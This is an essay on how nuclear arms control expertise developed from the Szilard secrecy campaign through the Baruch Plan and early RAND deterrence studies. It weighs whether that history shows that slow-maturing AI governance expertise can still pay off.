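# Nuclear arms control expertise after 1945 as a precedent for AI governance

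## The argument from nuclear history and the background it needs

In nuclear arms control, rival states agree to limit their nuclear arsenals. This practice began well after the weapons were invented. When the United States tested and used the atomic bomb in the summer of 1945, it had no developed theory of nuclear deterrence, and no international agency inspected nuclear plants. Over the following decades, a profession grew up to do this work. Strategists worked out when a nuclear arsenal makes war more or less likely, seismologists learned to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, and inspectors learned to account for other countries' uranium and plutonium.

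AI governance is a much younger field. In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020), who did much to start the field, defines its scope as how humanity should handle the transition to a world with advanced AI, and which institutions would help people make good decisions during it. Some of the people who fund and advise the field have looked to nuclear history to help judge whether it is still worth training experts who will need ten years, if very capable AI may arrive within a few.

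A technology arrives when it first exists in usable form. Nuclear weapons arrived in July and August 1945, but AI has no agreed arrival date. People in this debate mostly try to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did, and their forecasts differ by decades.

### The argument in three steps

Put briefly, the argument runs:

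1. Most of the people, theories and institutions that came to manage nuclear weapons appeared after 1945.
2. They still affected what happened.
3. So expertise in AI governance may pay off even if it matures after transformative AI arrives.

Scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, founded the Federation of American Scientists in November 1945. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an arm of the Air Force, became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica* credits its members with helping to define American nuclear strategy between 1945 and 1960. The economist Thomas Schelling published *The Strategy of Conflict*, one of the founding books of the subject, in 1960. *Where are all the nuclear experts?*, a newsletter from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, names him among the thinkers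 who devoted their careers to the nuclear threat.

It is harder to say whether the experts made a difference. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, gives the fullest recent statement of the view that they did. On his account, RAND and researchers close to it spent roughly fifteen years producing a vocabulary for nuclear strategy, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to stop nuclear weapons spreading to more countries, rested on that work. He thinks AI governance lacks a comparable vocabulary and should build one. But he makes the large concession that nobody will ever know whether the same ideas would have emerged without RAND. The treaty followed the theory by eight years, and the theory may have contributed a great deal to it, but the shared fear of two governments may have contributed much more.

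Earlier, related arguments make weaker claims. One appears in 80,000 Hours' *Even if we can’t lower catastrophic risks now, we should do something* (2015), a response to people who thought it too early to work on the risks of technologies that did not yet exist. In its hypothetical example, a memo arrives in 2050 announcing smarter-than-human AI within five years. That would be too little time to produce seasoned experts, credible policy proposals and smoothly running organisations. These take decades, so somebody has to start early.

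Dafoe reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from the competence, contacts and authority that researchers gain while doing it, rather than from the written answers it produces. He calls this the field-building model. Field-building more generally means recruiting, training and funding people, and founding institutions, so that expertise exists when it is needed. His nuclear example is the attempt at international control in 1945 and 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped others to see the danger, but the negotiations were shaped by espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the temperaments of a few officials. No early plan could have accounted for all of these. Dafoe would rather have adaptable experts available whom the people in power already trust.

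In both versions, the experts should be ready before the decisive moment. The three-step argument also allows for more than one such moment, some of which may come after arrival.

### Whose decision it bears on

The argument matters to people choosing between work that produces results in about one year and work that takes about ten. A foundation can pay for staff to work on a bill that a legislature is debating now, or it can endow a research institute. A student can take a policy job or begin a doctorate, and a university can offer a short course for officials or create a new department. These options differ in lead time, the years between starting to build a body of expertise and its first useful result. Wallsten's own proposal is an independent institute of about fourteen resident scholars, which would cost some $12 million a year and need a decade or more to produce its frameworks.

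The philosopher Toby Ord weighs quick projects against slower ones in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning when the arrival date of transformative AI is uncertain. His median year for its arrival (on a slightly different definition) is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred. He puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. A book needs roughly five years to have its effect, so he reckons a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. For people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be their best about half the time after allowing for this risk. Fewer people are doing quick work now than will be later, which Ord sees as a reason to favour it.

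Ord's sum treats a project that matures too late as worth nothing, and he does expect transformative AI to disrupt such plans badly. The nuclear precedent is, in effect, a reason to doubt the zero. Let *p* be the chance that transformative AI arrives before a project pays off, and *r* the share of its value that the project keeps if that happens. The project then keeps

(1 − *p*) + *pr*

of the value it would have had with no such deadline. Take somebody who puts *p* at 70% for a ten-year project. If *r* is zero the project keeps 30% of its value, and it has to promise more than three times as much as a one-year alternative that is sure to finish in time. If *r* is one half it keeps 65%, and about one and a half times as much will do. For Ord's book, with *p* at 20%, the same change in *r* only moves the figure from 80% to 90%. The numbers for *r* are invented, and nobody has measured it.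 Still, the arithmetic explains why the precedent should interest people who expect transformative AI soon more than people who expect it late.

### Fission, fissile material and the hydrogen bomb

In nuclear fission, a neutron strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom, such as uranium-235, and the nucleus splits into two lighter ones. The split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can go on to split other nuclei. Operators hold this chain reaction steady in a reactor, but in a bomb it grows out of control in about a millionth of a second.

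Fissile material can sustain such a chain reaction, and in practice it is mostly uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Both are hard to obtain. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, so a producer has to enrich it, to 3–5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for a modern weapon. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and the producer then has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarises a February 2026 meeting of nuclear and AI specialists where this overlap between electricity and weapons came up. The overlap means a civilian programme can hide a military one, but it also gives inspectors material to count.

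A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to compress and heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse, which releases much more energy than the fission bomb alone. The Hiroshima bomb had the force of roughly 15,000 tons of TNT. The first American hydrogen device had the force of about 10 million tons, some 700 times as much.

### Deterrence, arms control and verification

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it gains. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two ways a state can do this. It can persuade the attacker that the attack will probably fail, or that the consequences will be unacceptable whether it fails or not. Nuclear deterrence has relied mostly on the threat of consequences, since no defence was guaranteed to stop every bomber or missile.

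That threat works only if the weapons behind it would survive an attack. A state has a second-strike capability when it can retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, for instance because some of its missiles are on submarines that the attacker cannot find. If both rivals have this capability, neither gains by shooting first. If one fears losing it, that state has a reason to fire early in a crisis, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. So a weapon that threatens the other side's retaliatory force can make both sides less safe.

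Arms control follows from this. It consists of agreed limits on weapons between rivals who keep some of them, meant to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Schelling, explain that war is not a zero-sum game, because two enemies can both be better off for having avoided one. Disarmament is the reduction or abolition of the weapons themselves. 80,000 Hours' *Why you might not want to work on nuclear disarmament* says that campaigners have pressed nuclear states to disarm since the weapons first appeared, for moral as well as practical reasons, but that the present situation is not easy to leave. A treaty can serve both aims, as when it abolishes one class of missile and leaves the rest alone, but arms control need not involve disarmament. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, restricted defences against missiles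 and did not remove any warheads.

A party to any such agreement might cheat. Verification means collecting and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement, and the nuclear field has two main kinds. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and James McKeon complain that AI specialists who borrow from nuclear history tend to conflate them.

Within individual states, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear programmes declared as civilian really are civilian. It uses accounting, measurement and inspection, together called safeguards, to try to detect in good time whether anybody has diverted enough nuclear material to make a weapon. Verification between rival states has no standard form, because each agreement limits something different and has its own protocol. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors went to the other side's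 bases. Fujimoto and Benz describe the neutron-measuring equipment that inspectors used there to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. The network that monitors for nuclear tests, by contrast, works entirely from a distance.

For AI, checking that a company does not misuse its computing power would be domestic verification, while checking that the United States and China both respect a shared limit would be international verification. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology also limited it. If they are right, training more technical experts removes only some of the obstacles.

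### Chronology, 1938 to 1972

- December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann obtain chemical evidence of fission in Berlin.
- July and August 1945: the United States tests the first atomic bomb and then bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki.
- June 1946: Bernard Baruch presents the American plan for international control to the United Nations.
- May 1948: RAND becomes an independent nonprofit.
- August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb.
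- November 1952: the United States tests the first hydrogen device.
- December 1953: President Eisenhower proposes "Atoms for Peace", a programme of shared civilian nuclear technology.
- July 1957: the IAEA comes into being, and scientists from both blocs hold the first Pugwash conference.
- July and August 1958: Eastern and Western experts meet in Geneva to discuss the detection of nuclear tests.
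- 1960: Schelling publishes *The Strategy of Conflict*.
- August 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty.
- July 1968: the Non-Proliferation Treaty opens for signature.
- May 1972: the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 English-language articles and reports that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz searched two databases of academic journals, a preprint server and the open web, then followed up the reference lists of the works found. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear case. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging with any nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only argued for extending existing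 law to particular uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons.

She sorts them into four problem areas. Works on the early development and governance of transformative technologies mostly draw on the years between the discovery of fission and the failure of the first plans for control. Other researchers, concerned more broadly with international security risks and strategy, borrow from deterrence theory. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Researchers who study international institutions and agreements frequently discuss the IAEA, often to explain why a copy of it would not work for AI. In the newest area, domestic safety regulation, researchers draw more on nuclear power plants than on bombs. One proposal is that AI developers should have to show that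 certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as reactor operators do.

Hatz's main finding is that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Critics object that AI is general-purpose software and that private firms lead its development. Hatz replies that many authors draw on nuclear history for strategic concepts, warnings about what failed, or the knowledge that serious people once considered very ambitious schemes of international control, rather than for a policy to copy. On this view, it would be useful to learn that an IAEA for AI would fail.

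This is persuasive up to a point, although her selection rules probably favoured it, because they would have excluded any author who looked at the nuclear case and found nothing to recommend. It also supports the three-step argument less than it might seem to. Someone can borrow the term "second strike" without AI resembling the bomb, but predicting that late expertise will help because it did once before requires the two cases to be alike in at least one respect: important decisions must still be open when the expertise arrives, and experts must have the chance to influence them.

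None of Hatz's four areas focuses on the training of experts or its timing. The closest is work on military AI by Maas and a few others, who stress the role of expert communities in nuclear arms control. The historical studies of the early years that she discusses end at about 1951, and the later precedents in her survey are mostly established institutions and agreements, such as the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms control treaties. She treats the years in which people learned arms control mainly as a source of concepts.

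## Plans for controlling the bomb made between 1939 and 1946

Before 1947 almost nobody worked on controlling nuclear weapons for a living. Most of the physicists, officials and businessmen who tried to control them had other jobs. Many of their forecasts were correct, but governments acted on very few of them.

### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, began to wonder how to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons, patented the idea in 1934, and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes Szilard's 1935 plan for physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries to share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work,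 and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering. They also suspected him of wanting to make money.

The discovery of fission at the end of 1938 gave Szilard the right element, uranium. It could sustain a chain reaction only if each fission released enough new neutrons. In early 1939 two groups could measure this, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard worked with Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot's in Paris. When Szilard told Fermi that they should keep the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that they might have to stop publishing, and that he would cable if people agreed to do so.

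By mid-March both groups had found the extra neutrons. German troops occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia just as the Columbia physicists were finishing their papers for the *Physical Review*, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to hold them. They proposed that physicists keep submitting papers, to prove who had been first, but that editors not print them. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to hold back its results. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, doubted that the scheme could work but went along with it.

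Joliot refused. The cable had taken two months to arrive, and his group had already published its first result. He disliked secrecy on principle, and he needed to be first if he was to raise money for nuclear power. A muddled American press release had also convinced the group that the news was already public. In April, *Nature* printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which then started official research programmes.

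As far as the French could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group, and Szilard had no job. Weart thinks they might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. American physicists did stop publishing in the summer of 1940, when Gregory Breit asked them to. Breit chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and could write to journal editors in that capacity. It also helped that the French army was collapsing. His committee read American papers on fission and held back the sensitive ones, without government involvement. Breit's plan was close to the one Szilard had been proposing for years, which fits Dafoe's view that much of an expert's value lies in contacts and authority.

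Some of the papers that American physicists withheld in 1940 were important. The reactor they had in mind needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi's group had found that carbon would work. German physicists later mismeasured carbon's neutron absorption and gave up on it. They instead tried to use deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never had enough. Another withheld paper, by Louis Turner, described the route to plutonium, though Turner did not realise that this was the easiest way to a bomb.

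Katja Grace studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, to check whether he had foreseen a dangerous technology and reduced the risk from it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, says that his predictions were good, but that his patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military in it. Grace thinks his efforts probably slowed the German programme in expectation, though this may not have mattered much, because the programme fell far behind for other reasons. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee. Grace doubts that this committee caused the American project to accelerate later. According to Hatz, she concluded that Szilard had at best limited or ambiguous success.

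The essay *Are you really in a race?* is more critical of the scientists' other campaign, for an American bomb. Germany decided against a full bomb programme in 1942, so the essay argues that the scientists had no rival to race and may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. Grace's finding about the advisory committee makes it hard to blame this on the 1939 letter alone. But the essay also criticises the years of work that the scientists then put into the project, and that criticism is stronger.

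### Warnings from inside the project, 1944 and 1945

By 1944 Bohr believed that a bomb was near and that an arms race would follow the war. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount how he met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August to discuss this. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiating over international control. His memorandum to Roosevelt called for a full exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but did not explain who would inspect what, or what would happen to existing plants. Churchill considered him close to committing a crime. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but he had mainly come across as a possible security risk. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the project secret and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities.

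Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, had ready access to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. On 30 September 1944 they told him that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They wanted the United States to share the science, keep manufacturing and military details secret, and let an international organisation carry out inspections. Stimson was not ready for this, and in December he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviet Union nothing without a real concession in return.

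But Bush was still in his post a year later, and in November 1945 he sent the new Secretary of State, James Byrnes, a more detailed plan. It moved in stages from sharing basic research to inspections and finally to converting American bombs to peaceful uses. Byrnes took a version of it to Moscow in December, where Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. This is the clearest case of a wartime proposal that led to diplomatic action, and it depended on Bush being in office to try again.

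A committee at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, one of the Manhattan Project's main research sites, wrote the Jeffries Report in November 1944. Zay Jeffries, a metallurgist from General Electric, chaired the committee, and its members included Fermi and the physicist James Franck. The committee was mainly planning for research and industry after the war, but it also warned of an arms race and called for an international administration with police powers. The report stayed secret and led to no policy.

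Franck chaired the next Chicago committee. On 1 June 1945 the government's Interim Committee concluded that the United States should use the bomb against Japan without warning, and the news caused what Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls a flurry of activity in Chicago. Franck and six colleagues, including Szilard, finished their response, the Franck Report, by 11 June. Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of it. In the preamble, the committee disclaimed any authority on national or international policy, then explained why it had to discuss policy anyway.

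The Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) predicted that the bomb could not stay a secret American weapon "for more than a few years", and that without effective international control an arms race would begin as soon as the United States revealed it. The report recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first, because the United States would lose the trust it needed for an agreement if it used the bomb in a surprise attack. James Franck, the committee's chairman, took the report to Washington the day after it was finished. The Interim Committee met on 21 June and reaffirmed its recommendation to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

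### How long the monopoly lasted

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, eleven months after the end of the four years Bush and Conant had estimated. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) quotes a looser estimate by Franck's committee that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years, and the Soviet Union took a little over four. The committee was also right about the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

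General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, was the best-informed official but made the least accurate estimate. From November 1945 onwards he usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He thought it had no good uranium ore and that the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the good ore elsewhere. He treated this buying programme as a state secret, so he did not mention it when he gave his estimate, and others could not test the argument. Bush, Conant and Szilard all disagreed with him, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point properly, and Truman believed Groves.

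The scientists were not entirely right. They reasoned that physicists everywhere knew the basic facts, but *Are you really in a race?* attributes the Soviet Union's speed to espionage. (Toby Ord treats the same leaks as a warning against leaving AI safety work until the last moment.) The United States also helped by publishing an official account of the project, and the Soviet secret police had it translated and 30,000 copies printed. Even if spying saved the Soviet programme as much as five years, the ten-year estimate from Franck's committee was still right, whereas Groves's estimate would have been right only if spying had saved sixteen.

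### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

Byrnes now needed an American position to put to the new commission. He also wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his own department and away from Congress. In January 1946 he gave the job of drafting a position to a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and the committee appointed a board of five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority in Tennessee, chaired the board. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory; Chester Barnard, the president of a telephone company; and two industrial executives, Charles Thomas of Monsanto and Harry Winne of General Electric. The board had about seven weeks, from late January to mid-March.

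Oppenheimer taught the others the physics and wrote much of the draft. Zaidi and Dafoe say that the others knew little or nothing about atomic energy. This understates what Thomas knew, since he had run part of the bomb project's chemistry, but the plan did depend heavily on Oppenheimer's technical judgement.

The board first concluded that inspectors could not police plants that belonged to governments. The routes to reactor fuel and to a bomb overlap, so an inspector in a lawful national plant would have to find out whether anyone was diverting material, or intended to, while the government that owned the plant might be trying to hide it. The board also doubted that good scientists would want a career as policemen. Without research of their own, inspectors would fall behind and, as Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts the argument, would not know enough to recognise new threats.

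Next the board divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. The dangerous ones were mining uranium, producing enriched uranium or plutonium in quantity, and research on weapons. States would hand these over to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the mines, refineries and production plants. It would also do its own research, including research on explosives, so that its staff would be the first to know of any new route to a bomb. Medical uses, most research and power generation would stay in national hands, under licence.

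The authority's ownership of enrichment plants was meant to give early warning by making violations easy to identify. If inspectors found a plant owned by a state, they would not have to prove what it was for, because no state was allowed to own one. A state could still seize the authority's plants on its own soil, but other states would see this happen and could respond while the offender was still converting the plants to weapons use. The authority would also have spread its plants among countries so that none had a great advantage if the system broke down. The board set no punishments, relying instead on early warning and continued cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union.

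The safe list depended on denaturing, which the board hoped would make reactor fuel unusable in bombs. Oppenheimer suggested mixing the fuel with another isotope of the same element, which could not be removed by chemical means. This partly works for uranium, since ordinary power-reactor fuel is too dilute for a bomb, but a state with an enrichment plant can reverse the dilution. Denaturing does not make plutonium safe. The board admitted that a skilled country could undo denaturing with a large effort, but its plan still relied on the idea to leave power reactors to national governments. Other scientists and Groves criticised this soon after the report came out. The board also did not say whether the United Nations would keep the American bombs or destroy them. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because each choice had opponents in the United States.

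### The Baruch Plan at the United Nations

In March Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for a plan that others had written and brought in his own advisers, who knew little about the subject. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) describes the speech as introducing a revolutionary plan. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet answer five days later.

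| | Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines and refineries | The authority owns them | Private industry runs them under licence or inspection | No international ownership |
| American bombs | Phased handover, final use left open | The United States gives them up late in the process | Destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect |
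| Violations | Early warning, no fixed penalty | Swift and certain punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws, veto stays |

Baruch spent most of his effort trying to end the five permanent members' right to veto Security Council decisions on atomic matters, so that no power could protect itself from punishment. Acheson and others thought this was pointless, because the only sanction that mattered against a great power that broke the treaty was war, and the other powers could go to war without a vote. Baruch had told the American public that the issue was vital, which made it difficult for him to compromise.

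The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch's process would have started with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would have given up little until later. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game in which the Soviet Union held two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its ore, and Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have stopped after the survey with little loss.

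The talks went on until the end of the year, by which time both governments were using them mainly for propaganda. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The forum essay *you need to know about the baruch plan* follows the negotiations to 1949 and the commission to its end in 1952. After the arms agreements of 1972, Congress published a study of the failure, the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on National Security's *The Baruch Plan*. Its foreword recommended the study to a country preparing for the next round of talks.

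### Explanations of the failure

Stalin probably did not want an agreement on any terms the United States could have accepted. After Hiroshima he fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up the project. This is one man's memory, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. But his account fits Soviet actions, including a counterproposal that would have disarmed the United States almost at once.

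Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, instead emphasise the American terms. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of steps in the plan is good evidence for this. The two explanations are compatible. Nobody made Stalin a fairer offer, and without knowing how he would have responded to one, we cannot choose between them.

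Secrecy did harm mostly on the American side. Officials who expected a long monopoly saw little reason to give it up, and few of them knew how many bombs the country had. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, but at the end of that year the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal told him in 1947 how small the stockpile was.

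Domestic politics also hindered international control. Truman picked Baruch to please Congress and soon regretted it. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring turned the public against sharing anything. The scientists, who were the best organised supporters of international control, spent much of the year fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy in the United States.

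Better preparation might have removed these last two causes, but Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that it would have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a mortal threat to the Soviet Union, and only the United States had the bomb, so each step towards an agreement left one side or the other exposed. They consider the failure overdetermined and can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. If they are right, a larger body of experts could have given Truman a better plan in 1946 without securing a treaty.

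### The brief opening for radical proposals

Zaidi and Dafoe are impressed that the United States proposed international control at all. While it had a monopoly on the bomb, it offered, at least on paper, to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body with the right to own mines and factories inside sovereign states. There was no such plan for any other weapon at the time, and the nearest precedent they find is the interwar schemes for international control of aviation. They say people took the plan seriously because the bomb had frightened both the public and officials, a terrible war had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already building new institutions such as the United Nations, and the scientists, who had enormous prestige, backed the idea.

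They also call the support tenuous and cynical. Some officials backed negotiations because voters liked them, or because failed talks would make the Soviet Union look bad. Truman had lost interest by mid-1946, about a year after the first test. This is only one case, as they acknowledge, so it can show that an opening of this kind is possible, but not how often one occurs or how long it usually lasts.

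The opportunity for agreement with the Soviet Union was already shrinking while Lilienthal's board wrote its plan. A spy scandal broke in February 1946. That same month, the diplomat George Kennan sent his long telegram from Moscow, arguing against cooperation with the Soviet Union, and in March Churchill gave his speech about an iron curtain across Europe. The board could have started sooner only if Roosevelt, and then Truman, had let more people know about the bomb before Hiroshima.

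## Deterrence theory at RAND and the birth of arms control theory, 1946 to 1961

The Baruch Plan would have taken nuclear weapons out of national control. A few academics were already asking how states could live with the bomb if every such plan failed. Over the next fifteen years, their answers developed into a theory of deterrence and then a theory of arms control.

### Brodie and Viner in 1946

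Bernard Brodie was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the United States bombed Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped working on sea power within days and began a book about nuclear strategy. By February 1946 he and four colleagues had drafted *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946).

In the best-known chapter, his own *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie took up Oppenheimer's remark that the bomb was a weapon for aggressors. He thought this would be true only if the aggressor had no reason to fear retaliation. A state gains little by destroying its enemy's cities if it loses its own a few hours or days later. Retaliation does not have to be certain, because a good chance of it may be enough to deter an attacker. Brodie wrote that the military establishment had until then existed mainly to win wars,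 but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them."

He also described the force that could do this. It would be based away from the cities on many large, widely separated reservations, with its bombs and their carriers underground as far as possible. It would have its own communications, and its commander could act alone once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country. His description already included much of what strategists later meant by a second-strike capability.

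The economist Jacob Viner had reached a similar conclusion in a talk to the American Philosophical Society in November 1945. In *The Implications of the Atomic Bomb for International Relations* (reprinted 2024), he questions the common assumption that a country would gain a great deal by striking first, asking what difference it would make if one side lost its cities in the morning and the other lost its own by noon. He thought the bomb might restore some influence to small countries that could build it. He looked mostly to careful diplomacy among the great powers to keep the peace. Brodie borrowed Viner's point that a world with only two great powers is dangerous because each knows exactly whom to fear.

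Both men thought of cities as the main target, and neither saw how vulnerable a retaliatory force could be. Brodie wanted to protect the bombs and their carriers, but he doubted that an attacker could count on destroying all of them in a first strike, and he didn't estimate how many would survive. He expected a war to open with hundreds or thousands of bombs, though the United States then had fewer than ten, and he thought rockets with a range of thousands of miles were still far off.

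He also wrote that once a war had started, each side's fear that the other was about to use the bomb might lead it to use its own first. But he did not apply this reasoning to peacetime, or ask whether the United States might be better off if Soviet bombs were safe from attack.

Two scholars without secret information worked out the principle of nuclear deterrence within months. Finding out whether any actual force could meet its requirements took much longer and meant seeing the war plans.

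### Project RAND

General Henry Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep the scientists who had worked for him during the war. At the end of 1945 he set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in Santa Monica, with $10 million of unspent wartime research money. Its first report, in May 1946, was a design study for an artificial satellite. Rival manufacturers distrusted a project that advised the Air Force from inside Douglas, and in 1948 RAND became independent, with help from the Ford Foundation.

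The first recruits were mainly engineers, mathematicians and physicists, some of whom had done operational research during the war. In 1947 RAND held a conference in New York to find social scientists, and the next year it hired Charles Hitch to run an economics division and the sociologist Hans Speier to run one for social science. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, was a consultant. Brodie arrived in 1951, the same year as Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had no background in military affairs.

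The Air Force paid for most of the work but left RAND considerable freedom to choose and reframe problems. RAND's analysts argued bluntly. Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist who spent the summer of 1958 there, was supposed to be taking notes at his first meeting but ventured an opinion. The physicist Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. *Are you really in a race?*, which draws on Ellsberg's memoir, reports that he was delighted and felt he had found a home.

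### The bomber basing study

In the summer of 1951 the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, asked RAND about bases for Strategic Air Command's bombers. RAND sped up the work in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and finished the first phase in 1953. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), followed in April 1954. It was meant to explain how to choose bases in general and to find the best ones for the bomber force of 1956 to 1961.

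Most of that force would consist of about 1,600 B-47s, including reconnaissance versions. A B-47 could reach a target 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling, but bases in the United States were 3,300 to more than 6,000 nautical miles from Soviet industry. The Air Force therefore planned to keep most of the B-47s at about thirty domestic bases in peacetime and move them overseas when a war began.

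The choice of a base depended on its distance from four places: the target, a good point of entry through Soviet defences, the source of supplies, and the bases from which Soviet aircraft could attack. An overseas base was usefully close to the first two but too close to the last. Wohlstetter's team compared four ways of handling this trade-off.

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | Attraction | Main weakness |
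|---|---|---|
| Advanced bases overseas | Short flights to the target | Easy for Soviet bombers to reach |
| Intermediate bases overseas | Fewer Soviet aircraft can reach them | Long flights, and still vulnerable to atomic attack |
| American bases, with refuelling in the air | Little exposure overseas | Tankers take most of the budget |
| American bases, with refuelling on the ground overseas | Cheap extra range and short stops | Needs good warning at home and many places to stop |

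Extending bombers' range with tankers was very expensive. A B-47 force that used them to reach 3,600 nautical miles would cost three times as much as one flying 1,750 miles without them, and at 5,200 miles it would cost ten times as much. Adding an overseas refuelling base raised the three-year cost of a bomber wing by only about 15%. For a campaign to destroy 80% of a list of Soviet industrial targets, a force refuelled by tankers cost 3.2 times as much as one refuelled on the ground.

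The team then calculated the damage a Soviet attack on the bases would do. At most bases, a 40-kiloton bomb aimed with ordinary accuracy would destroy or badly damage at least 80% of the aircraft on the ground. A surprise attack that delivered 120 bombs to the United States could eliminate 75% to 85% of the medium bombers. With enough warning, crews could fly the bombers away first, and the loss would fall below 20%. If 1,600 bombers were in the United States at the time, that would mean 240 to 400 survivors without warning and more than 1,280 with it.

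There would be no time to evacuate the overseas bases. Five-sixths of them lay within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor, and a small number of bombs could destroy most of the bombers that had survived the attack on the United States.

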